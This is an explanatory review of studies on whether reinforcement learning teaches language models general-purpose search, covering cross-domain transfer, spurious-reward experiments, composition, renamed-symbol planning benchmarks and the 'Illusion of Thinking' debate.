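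The starting model may matter more than the similarity of the domains. The three copies came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. They gained little or nothing in other domains, whereas the base model that Yang and colleagues trained gained around 20 points in mathematics. This difference would be expected if most of the transfer came from eliciting ordinary reasoning, because a model that already reasons fluently has less left to elicit.

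### Learning how to answer

Some of the transfer in base models may have nothing to do with reasoning. GPQA offers four choices per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The model Yang and colleagues trained started at 8% to 11% and was still below 25% after training on mathematics or logic. It probably gave many answers in a form the marking program couldn't read, so the gains of 9 and 13 points could come from learning to write a readable answer.

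In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Training only on code raised the base model's score from 0.27% to 31.24%. The instruct version of the same model, which had also learned to follow instructions, scored 31.50% before the team's code training and 32.14% after it. Much of the base model's gain may therefore have come from learning how to respond to a question, rather than from transfer between programming and logic.

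The template, the standard wording that introduces each problem, can also change a model's score. Li and colleagues trained the base model on knights and knaves puzzles, then tested it on Zebra puzzles. It scored 30.69% with the template from training and 0.56% with another. On MATH500, the instruct version fell from 73.2% to 1.8% when its template changed. These differences are larger than most reported transfer gains, and they involve no change to the model's weights.

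Instruct models are therefore better for measuring transfer. Training the instruct version on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised its score on MATH500 from 69.0% to 73.2% and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that takes much trial and error, from 24.4% to 34.0%. Its HumanEval score fell from 82.9% to 74.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that puzzles help with mathematics but not with code, and suspect that the puzzles' rigid answer format harms code performance. In the base model, training on knights and knaves alone lowered the average code score from 67.5% to 56.1%, but training on it together with a second kind of puzzle raised the score to 71.4%.

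The gain on Countdown is the best evidence in this group for something like search, since the two puzzles look different but trying possibilities helps with both. However, training on ordinary mathematics raised the Countdown score slightly more, to 35.3%, so the gain may have little to do with the search that knights and knaves requires. The results are also uncertain because some tests are small. Li and colleagues used a set of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and report 20% for the knights-and-knaves base model in one table and 10% in another, a difference of three problems.

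### What rewards can and cannot teach

Researchers can test the elicitation account directly by giving rewards that contain no useful information. Most of the transfer experiments used GRPO, a method that makes answers more likely if their reward is above the average for the same problem. If a coin flip decides the rewards, they don't depend on which answers were right, so any gain must come from something the model could already do.

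Shao and colleagues (2025) found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially when trained with random or even incorrect rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three versions of this test: rewarding answers at random, rewarding only wrong answers, and rewarding the model for repeating a wrong answer it often gives. The paper attributes unreliable gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen test questions during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

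Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on data the model had not seen, judging by its listed training sources. The paper argues that these updates mainly change the entropy of the model's outputs, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers. If a model already prefers the right method, making it less random can raise its score without teaching it anything. Cheng and colleagues note that gains from uninformative rewards are often large in Qwen models and much smaller in other families. This is a serious problem for the transfer studies, since nearly all of them rely on Qwen.

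*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes close to the control suggested earlier, in which a second copy of the model trains on tasks that need no search. It compares training on mathematics problems with training on chat prompts, where another model scores the replies for quality. Chat training improved scores in mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. The experiments limited answer length and did not use the models' extended reasoning mode, so they might have missed an advantage of mathematics training on problems that need long searches. Still, they show that better scores in mathematics and code are not a sign that a model has learned to search.

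Another test of elicitation asks whether the original model could already find the answers by luck and persistence. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raised that rate to 60%, the improvement would look like a new ability on the usual one-attempt score, even though the original model could already produce the solution.

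In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used, and training often reduced the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, could extend that range. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without creating new reasoning abilities.

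Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison and got a mixed result. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the base model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout. Training widened the range of Zebra puzzles both models could solve, although the training data included puzzles of the same kind. Some of the newly solved puzzles could be ones that the base model had been able to reason through but not answer in the right format. The results also depended on how randomly the models chose their words.

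Allowing many attempts can also make the base model look better at reasoning than it is. Random guessing solves a knights-and-knaves puzzle with eight islanders within 64 attempts about 22% of the time. This makes pass@$k$ a poor measure of reasoning when there are few possible answers. Even when the base model can actually solve the problems, it may be doing so by search.

### New combinations of skills

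Experiments on composition pose the strongest challenge to a pure elicitation account. Suppose a model can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately but fails at $f(g(x))$. If training fixes this, the model has learned something that neither skill provides alone. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations when the model already has the separate skills.

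*Select and Improve* (2026) finds a narrower effect. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The model first learned from worked examples. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations then brought large improvements if those examples had included chains of two, but none if they had included only single calculations, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning may be able to extend a model's ability to combine skills, but only if the model already succeeds at least occasionally.

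*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit in mathematics. Models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of strategy. Training on combined tasks seems to work better. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that it improves both the combined skill and the separate ones, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

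Composition would help a system that searches, because predicting the result of a plan means applying each action to the outcome of the previous one. But computing $f(g(x))$ involves no choice between alternatives. A model that has learned to follow longer chains may predict consequences more reliably and still be unable to select which chain to follow. These experiments are therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a new transferable procedure, but not that it teaches general-purpose search.

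Finding a counterexample to a false theorem is closer to search, because the solver has to generate candidate objects and test whether they break the claim. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model on this task and tested it on four standard mathematics benchmarks. Scores improved after reinforcement learning but not after imitation of worked solutions, and the paper argues that the answer format does not explain the difference. However, models tend to improve at mathematics after almost any training, so the result would be much more informative if the same training had also helped with an unfamiliar puzzle.

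### Habits that make trial and error work

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve its trial and error. The study uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little knowledge but a fair amount of search, since there are up to 3,888 ways to combine four numbers two at a time.

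They gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. After around 30 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen was already more inclined than Llama to show four habits in its reasoning traces:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
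- backtracking, or giving up an approach that fails
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target to the numbers needed to reach it

Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and its performance rose to match or exceed Qwen's. Llama did equally well when all of the examples showed the habits but ended in wrong answers. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so the extra text alone was not enough.

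When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. At first Qwen wrote comments, for example that a product was too high, but late in training it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. This is generate-and-test in the reasoning trace, so it meets a modest definition of search. A language model can evidently learn to search this way through reinforcement learning, at least within one game.

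The experiment offers less support for a search process that works in many domains, because the priming examples and the tests were all Countdown problems. Gandhi and colleagues raised this concern and, in another experiment, continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and edited to emphasise the four habits. Llama then improved at Countdown as much as Qwen did. This is a real case of transfer, from general mathematical writing to a number game, though the two are not very far apart.

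Procedures, elicitation and search may all have contributed to Qwen's success in Countdown. Qwen may have learned to backtrack in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may then have strengthened the habit until it amounted to a simple search. It is still unclear whether such a model would compare alternatives equally well in an unfamiliar domain, or would only try again in places where it has seen others do so.

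### Larger models

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and the 2026 work does not settle whether scale affects transfer. Yang and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters, and *Where and What to Reward?* relied mainly on models with 4 and 8 billion. The available evidence does not suggest that transfer broadens with size. Cheng and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern in their two model sizes, and Hu and colleagues found no clear trend across model families ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The AIME result is a reason for caution, because only the 32-billion-parameter model exceeded what its base model could do with many attempts.

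Current frontier models may well behave differently, but their scores are hard to use as evidence of transfer. Hu and colleagues point out that developers usually train strong reasoning models on a mixture of domains, so an outsider can't tell which training caused which gain. Testing larger models properly would mean training a separate copy on each domain, which is expensive.

### A design that would separate the explanations

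The existing studies vary familiarity and search demand together. Mathematics is familiar to the models, while the logic puzzles are less familiar and also require trying more alternatives. A better experiment would train a model on tasks that need a lot of search, then test it on pairs of tasks that are equally familiar but need different amounts of search.

Li and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of search practice during training. They trained copies of the same instruct model on either ordinary mathematics problems or Countdown, which requires more search. If practice in search transfers, the Countdown copy should have done better on logic puzzles. It scored 24.3% on knights and knaves, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary mathematics copy, and 29.4% on Zebra puzzles, compared with 29.7%. The extra search practice brought no visible benefit. But the two copies had also practised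 different kinds of mathematics, and neither type of logic puzzle had an equally familiar version that required less search.

A fairer comparison would give both copies Countdown numbers. One copy would search for an expression that reaches the target. The other would receive a finished expression, such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, calculate its value and say whether it equals the target. Both would practise arithmetic, checking and the answer format, but only the first would have to find a solution. Starting from an instruct model and giving both copies the same amount of training would remove several other differences.

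The targets could be invented puzzles, such as moving goods around a warehouse, each written in two versions with the same rules, vocabulary and solution length. In the low-search version, only one move would make sense at each step. In the high-search version, several moves would look equally good, but most would lead to a dead end a few steps later. Because the rules would be new, pretraining should not favour either version. The testers could check this by measuring how well the original model predicts each text.

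Let $S$ be the score of the copy that practised search and $C$ the score of the comparison copy. The quantity of interest is

$$D = (S_{\text{high}} - C_{\text{high}}) - (S_{\text{low}} - C_{\text{low}}).$$

For example, if the scores were 50% and 38% on the high-search version and 70% and 68% on the low-search version, $D$ would be 12 − 2 = 10 points. Subtracting the low-search difference removes any general benefit of Countdown training, such as clearer answers. With 1,000 problems per score, sampling error in $D$ would be at most about 3 points. Training results also vary by chance, so each copy would need several training runs. The scores should stay well away from 0% and 100%, where there is no room for a difference.

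If training on Countdown taught the model a search process that works across domains, $D$ should be clearly positive in several unrelated puzzles and grow as the testers add alternatives. If it taught only checking and other shared procedures, $D$ should be close to zero. A positive $D$ could still mean that training had drawn out a search ability the model gained in pretraining. A third copy, trained to find Countdown solutions but rewarded at random, would help to distinguish these explanations. If it improved on the high-search puzzles as much as the copy with real rewards, the model probably had the ability already. If it improved less, and the original model also failed those puzzles over many attempts, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had taught the model to search.

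## Planning when every symbol is renamed

Invented puzzles stop a model from relying on familiar material. An easier way to do this is to replace every name in an existing puzzle with a meaningless string. Renaming should defeat heuristics tied to familiar words but do little harm to search.

### The same action under another name

Planning researchers usually write puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For each action, a PDDL file lists the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action makes true or false. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, print a renamed version of picking up a block from the table. The table puts it next to the original:

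| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up x | act1 x |
| Required beforehand | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | pred3 x, pred1 x, pred5 |
| Becomes true | holding x | pred2 x |
| Becomes false | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | pred3 x, pred1 x, pred5 |

A classical planner, a search program that works from such descriptions, never uses the meaning of a name. It checks whether the facts an action requires are among the current facts. If they are, it adds some facts and deletes others. As long as each new name replaces the old one everywhere, every check has the same result. After renaming, the four-block puzzle from the first section still has 88 legal sequences of four actions, three of which reach the goal. The relaxed version of the puzzle gives the same estimates, so A* makes the same choices.

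A language model does lose something when the symbols are renamed, because it can otherwise use associations between ordinary English words without working through the rules. For example, "holding" tends to follow "picking up", and a block that has another block "on top" of it is plainly not free. When an action is called "act1", the model has to get everything from the lists of facts.

### Mystery Blocksworld

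Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners were domain-independent. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Their Mystery Blocksworld has a deceptive version, in which "pickup" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "ontable" becomes "planet". A randomised version uses strings of letters and digits instead.

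Without a solved example, GPT-4 found valid plans for 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, one of the deceptive problems and none of the randomised ones. With an example that tracked the state after every action, it still solved only 54 of the deceptive problems.

GPT-4's plans for the renamed problems did not help even as starting points for another planner. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to a planner that repairs flawed plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, the planner needed 8.9 steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's plan, slightly more than without it. They concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since renaming should not affect reasoning.

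OpenAI's o1 models, which write long reasoning traces before answering, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld ones. In Logistics, its score fell from 94% to 52% when the names changed. Mystery Blocksworld was public by then and might have been in the training data, so the researchers also made a new version with random strings as names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports a score of 37.3% for the o1 family on this version, while the planner Fast Downward solved every problem in about a quarter of a second.

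These results were already hard to explain with only heuristics tied to particular words. But the problems had only three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, and renaming still reduced the number that o1-preview solved by nearly half.

### A harder test of newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports the most thorough renaming experiment. The experiment uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, with the same range of sizes as the tasks in one track of the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

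Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A standard validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all action, predicate and object names with random strings. The comparison planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

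| System | Original names | Renamed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

Scorpion Maidu was the strongest of the three planners. It won the competition's 2023 track for finding any valid plan.

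Word-bound heuristics could account for all of GPT-4.1's score and perhaps a good part of DeepSeek-R1's, but they can account for very little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of 14 tasks might be mostly chance. Treating its two totals as independent samples gives the difference a standard error of about 13 tasks, although the true figure is probably smaller because the same tasks appear in both versions. GPT-5's drop of 53 tasks is much too large to be chance. Results for single domains are noisier; for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 more Spanner tasks after renaming than before.

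Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. That training may have included planning problems, so the jump is not clear evidence of transfer.

### When the model recognises the disguise

Renaming leaves a problem's structure unchanged, so a model may still recognise a familiar puzzle and reuse what it learned about it. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained to plan answered renamed Blocksworld problems with the original Blocksworld actions. This may be an early case of such recognition, but the plans were flawed because the renamed problems did not contain those actions.

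Gemini 3.1 Pro recognises domains better. For example, in its traces it identifies Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the rules alone. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

After renaming, Gemini lost 7 of 141 tasks (5.0%) in the domains it did not recognise: four in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. In the domains it recognised, it lost a net 7 of 104 (6.7%), because it solved four more Transport tasks than before but lost 11 of 74 in the other three. If recognition had kept Gemini's score up, it should have lost a larger share of tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

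There is therefore no sign that recognising a domain kept Gemini's score up, although the two groups of domains differ in too many ways to rule out that it helped. Gemini might also recognise a domain without mentioning it in the trace. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that Gemini's ability can't be reduced to recalling domains. This seems right, but a model can have a policy for a domain it doesn't recall, if the policy is simple enough to work out from the rules.

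### Do the other domains need search?

In Spanner, an agent walks towards a gate, collects spanners on the way and uses them to tighten nuts. It cannot walk back, and each spanner works only once. The obvious policy is to pick up every spanner and then tighten every nut.

Spanner tasks require no search, yet they cause trouble for planners that use the relaxation described in the first section. The relaxation assumes that actions never make anything false, so a spanner never wears out and one seems enough for all the nuts. This probably explains why LAMA, a well-known planner, solves only 15 of the 45 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves all 45 with the original names and 44 with the new ones. A model can therefore beat a planner without being better at search.

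In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which domains have simple policies. They asked language models to write a Python program for each domain that picks the next action from the current state. They then ran the best program for each domain on 90 tasks, without any search over plans. The programs solved every task in Spanner and in Miconic, where an elevator takes passengers to their floors.

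The programs also solved every Spanner and Miconic task when the models that wrote them had seen only symbols such as "p2" and "o1". A language model can therefore write a complete policy from a description with meaningless names. In Blocksworld, however, programs written without the usual names did significantly worse.

The next table compares the policies, which the models wrote with the original names in view, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu.

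| Domain | Recognised by Gemini | Gemini, original (of 45) | Gemini, renamed (of 45) | Scorpion Maidu (of 45) | Written policy (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 | 90 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 | 0 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 | 90 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 | 23 | 11 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 | 45 | 90 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 | 31 | 12 |
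| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 | 30 | 90 |

Childsnack is less clear than Spanner. The task is to make sandwiches and serve them to children, some of whom have allergies. The written policies solved only 11 tasks, but Chen and colleagues still count Childsnack and Rovers as tractable when any valid plan is acceptable. A sensible Childsnack policy would make the allergy-safe sandwiches first, while the ingredients last, and then the rest. Corrêa and colleagues give Childsnack and Spanner as examples of domains with repetitive action patterns, in which language models do especially well.

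Under the original names, Gemini solved 141 tasks in the unrecognised domains. Of these, 125 come from Spanner, Miconic and Childsnack, and only 16 from Rovers, where planetary rovers collect samples, take pictures and send back data. The three planners each solve 28 to 34 Rovers tasks. Gemini may do worse because it loses its place in Rovers plans, which can exceed 1,000 steps, rather than because it searches poorly. It also solves only 36 of the 45 Miconic tasks, while the planners solve them all. Miconic needs no search, so Gemini's failures there probably have a similar cause.

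Results from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also suggest that the unrecognised domains are easy to work out from the rules. In those four domains, GPT-5 lost 23 of 132 tasks (17%) when the symbols were renamed, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 26 of 107 (24%). In the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 30 of 73 (41%) and DeepSeek-R1 lost 38 of 50 (76%). Perhaps these two models had relied on what they knew about the better-known domains and could not use it without the names. The recognised group also includes Sokoban and Floortile, for which the models of Chen and colleagues could not write a working policy.

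Sokoban is the domain most likely to require search. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. A model that recognises the puzzle may know useful heuristics, such as keeping boxes out of corners, but no simple policy for solving it. Gemini's 14 solutions to renamed Sokoban tasks are therefore perhaps the best hint of search in the experiment. However, the tasks have between 1 and 78 boxes, and the total does not show whether Gemini solved mainly those with few boxes, where much of the work can be finding a route.

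### A larger drop in a smaller study

Debnath and colleagues found that renaming hurt performance much more. They tested Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, on 40 small Blocksworld tasks and renamed a growing share of the actions and predicates. With the original names, 67.5% of its plans were valid. This fell to 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. With renaming, the model produced more malformed and illegal actions, but it never refused to answer.

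This is a relative drop of 41%, the same as DeepSeek-R1's in the larger study. The result therefore disagrees mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, most likely because of the difference in models. Qwen2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached a limit of 65,536. Qwen's prompt also called for step-by-step thinking but only the plan as output, which left little room to work out what each string meant.

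Plan length does not explain the larger drop. The Blocksworld tasks that Debnath and colleagues used can each be solved in 10 steps or fewer, and many of the plans Gemini had to produce were far longer. If longer plans caused larger drops, Gemini's performance should have fallen more.

The small sample makes the size of the drop uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 52.0% to 79.9% with the original names and 26.3% to 55.4% with all names replaced. Since both conditions use the same 40 tasks, the loss of 11 solved tasks is more convincing than these overlapping intervals suggest. But the same model solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of a separate set of 40 renamed ones. Debnath and colleagues leave this odd result as an open question and make no claim about frontier models.

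The choice of new names also matters. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used random English words, which can mislead a model as well as deprive it of cues. On Blocksworld, success fell from 89% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 92% to 44% for OpenAI's o4-mini. They then trained a small language model to choose names that would make plans fail. With these names, success fell further, to 33% for DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for o4-mini.

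The chosen names reduced success even more in Unlock, where an agent picks up a key and opens a door. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 83% to 14%, although the task hardly requires search. In another simple task, walking to an object, DeepSeek-R1 could recover the ordinary meaning of most names when asked, and it planned well from its own translation. But it often failed to interpret the names and plan at the same time. This counts against general-purpose search in that model.

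### More reasoning for the same puzzle

Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on renamed tasks. Renaming adds no alternatives, so a search guided only by the structure of the problem would take the same number of steps as before. The extra tokens must come from other work, or from a search that had used the words as a guide and has to examine more options without them. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the model was searching to make up for the missing words.

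Some of the other work is mundane, such as writing out random strings, which usually take more tokens than "stack". The model may also write down what each string seems to mean and reread the rules more often.

Obadinma and Zhu counted how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote words such as "wait", which often signal a correction. With random English names, its Blocksworld output grew by 82%, while these words increased by only 35%. In the task about walking to an object, the output grew by 13% and the average number of these words fell from 61 to 28. If most of the extra text consisted of trying and rejecting moves, the words should have increased about as much as the output. The measure is crude because a model can drop an option without writing "wait". Gemini may also behave differently.

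*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to suspect bookkeeping. It tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems, and the pattern of right and wrong answers pointed to two separate abilities. The first is judging which actions are possible and what they change, and the second is judging which facts can ever become true and which must hold at some point in every successful plan. Longer reasoning improved the first but did little for the second. If the same is true of Gemini, its extra tokens mostly help it keep track of renamed facts.

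How much renaming lengthens traces on different kinds of task would be a better measure than the number of tokens. If traces grow by the same factor whether a task offers one sensible move per step or many, the extra text is probably overhead. If the factor rises with the number of sensible moves, the model is probably searching more because it has lost its word-based heuristics.

### What success under renaming rules out

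Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 solutions make it very unlikely that its planning consists mainly of heuristics tied to familiar words. The same conclusion isn't justified for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-72B, so it doesn't generalize to all language models.

It is unclear how Gemini finds its plans. If it recognises the domain, it could translate the problem back into the original terms and follow a known policy. In its Blocksworld traces, it often describes the familiar policy of putting every block on the table and then building. If it doesn't recognise the domain, it could work out a policy from the rules. That would be a considerable general ability and might involve search, but following the policy would not involve search. For many tasks, it might also be enough to track the state carefully and make a sensible guess at each step.

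Disguising a task differently, as Bohnet and colleagues do in their graph version of Blocksworld, could make it harder to recognize, and games with unknown rules also leave out the task description. But neither change forces a model to compare alternatives. The most useful renamed tasks for detecting search would be ones like Sokoban, which have no simple policy, at sizes where finding a route is not most of the problem.

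## Problems with longer solutions

A long plan can be easier to find than a short one, so a test of search has to separate the length of a solution from how much search the problem requires. Testers often make planning problems harder by making their solutions longer, for example by adding disks or blocks to move. A model that fails beyond some size then appears to have reached the limit of its reasoning, even if the larger problems require little search.

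### Long plans without search

In the Tower of Hanoi, $N$ disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must bring the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other $N-1$ must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

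$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1.$$

A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, but a simple rule generates all of them. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The only choice is the direction, which depends on whether the number of disks, $N$, is odd or even.

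In contrast, Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, has short solutions that are hard to find. A solution with four numbers takes only three operations, but there is no simple rule for choosing a correct sequence from the 3,888 possible ones.

An unguided search with $b$ options per step (the branching factor) and $d$ steps has up to $b^d$ sequences to check. A general policy does a roughly constant amount of work $c$ per step, or $cd$ in total. If $b$ is 3, going from 10 steps to 20 raises the number of sequences from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion but only doubles the policy's work.

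A search can avoid much of this growth by remembering which positions it has already seen. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, with up to three legal moves at each point, so there are more than $10^{121}$ sequences of that length. But each disk can only be on one of three pegs, so there are only $3^8$ = 6,561 positions. A very good heuristic helps even more, because a search that always tries the right action first does a constant amount of work per step. Steady effort therefore does not rule out search, even though steeply rising effort is a sign of it.

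### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which Apple researchers published in June 2025, is the best-known test of longer solutions. It used four puzzles whose solutions lengthen at different rates.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, never moving backwards | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
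| River Crossing | Take $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to $N$ |
| Blocks World | Interleave two stacks of blocks into one, with a third space to work in | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. It also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

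The reasoning models' traces also got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. This decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. A system that was still searching should have used more of the allowance, so the decline counts against persistent search. It does not show whether the models had no other approaches to try or stopped early because the answer would be too long to write.

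Claude's traces do contain something like generate and test. On medium puzzles, Claude wrote down wrong solutions first and correct ones later. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which is odd for a search with a working test for success. The prompt also told the models to list all the moves for each potential solution they explored, so some of the listed solutions may have come from the instructions.

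In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, and accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the models' difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was not in finding the method. They either knew it already or could not carry it out reliably when told, so their collapse on this puzzle is weak evidence about their ability to search.

Critics suggested that the algorithm was no help because the models had memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying an algorithm did not help with Checker Jumping either, which is less familiar. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it would still have to do all the exploring, so the lack of improvement does not show that the model failed to execute a known solution.

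River Crossing gives better evidence against search. With three actors, three agents and a two-person boat, the shortest solution has 11 crossings, and Claude usually made an illegal move by about the fourth. Each of the six people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most $2^7$ = 128 positions, far fewer than the 6,561 for eight disks, and a competent searcher would find the puzzle easy. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples with more people are scarce on the web, which would explain the failures if the models depended on solutions they had seen.

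### The disputed "Comment"

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, subtitled "A Comment", argued that the collapse came mostly from faults in the experiments. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing and ran the experiments himself. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) presented the paper as a detailed rebuttal by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The Decoder reported that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen says he meant it as obvious satire, but a researcher then told him that many real conference submissions were about as good.

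The first version stated that each Hanoi move takes five tokens but used ten in its formulas. It also assumed that models write out the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which made the puzzles look much longer than they were. The second version corrects both mistakes, although its reference list still gives Apple's paper the identifier of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. It therefore carries little authority, but most of its arguments are easy to check.

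Its argument about output limits mostly fails. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the full 12-disk solution, yet the models collapsed at or before about nine disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts this but argues that models choose to stop early, citing outputs in which one wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

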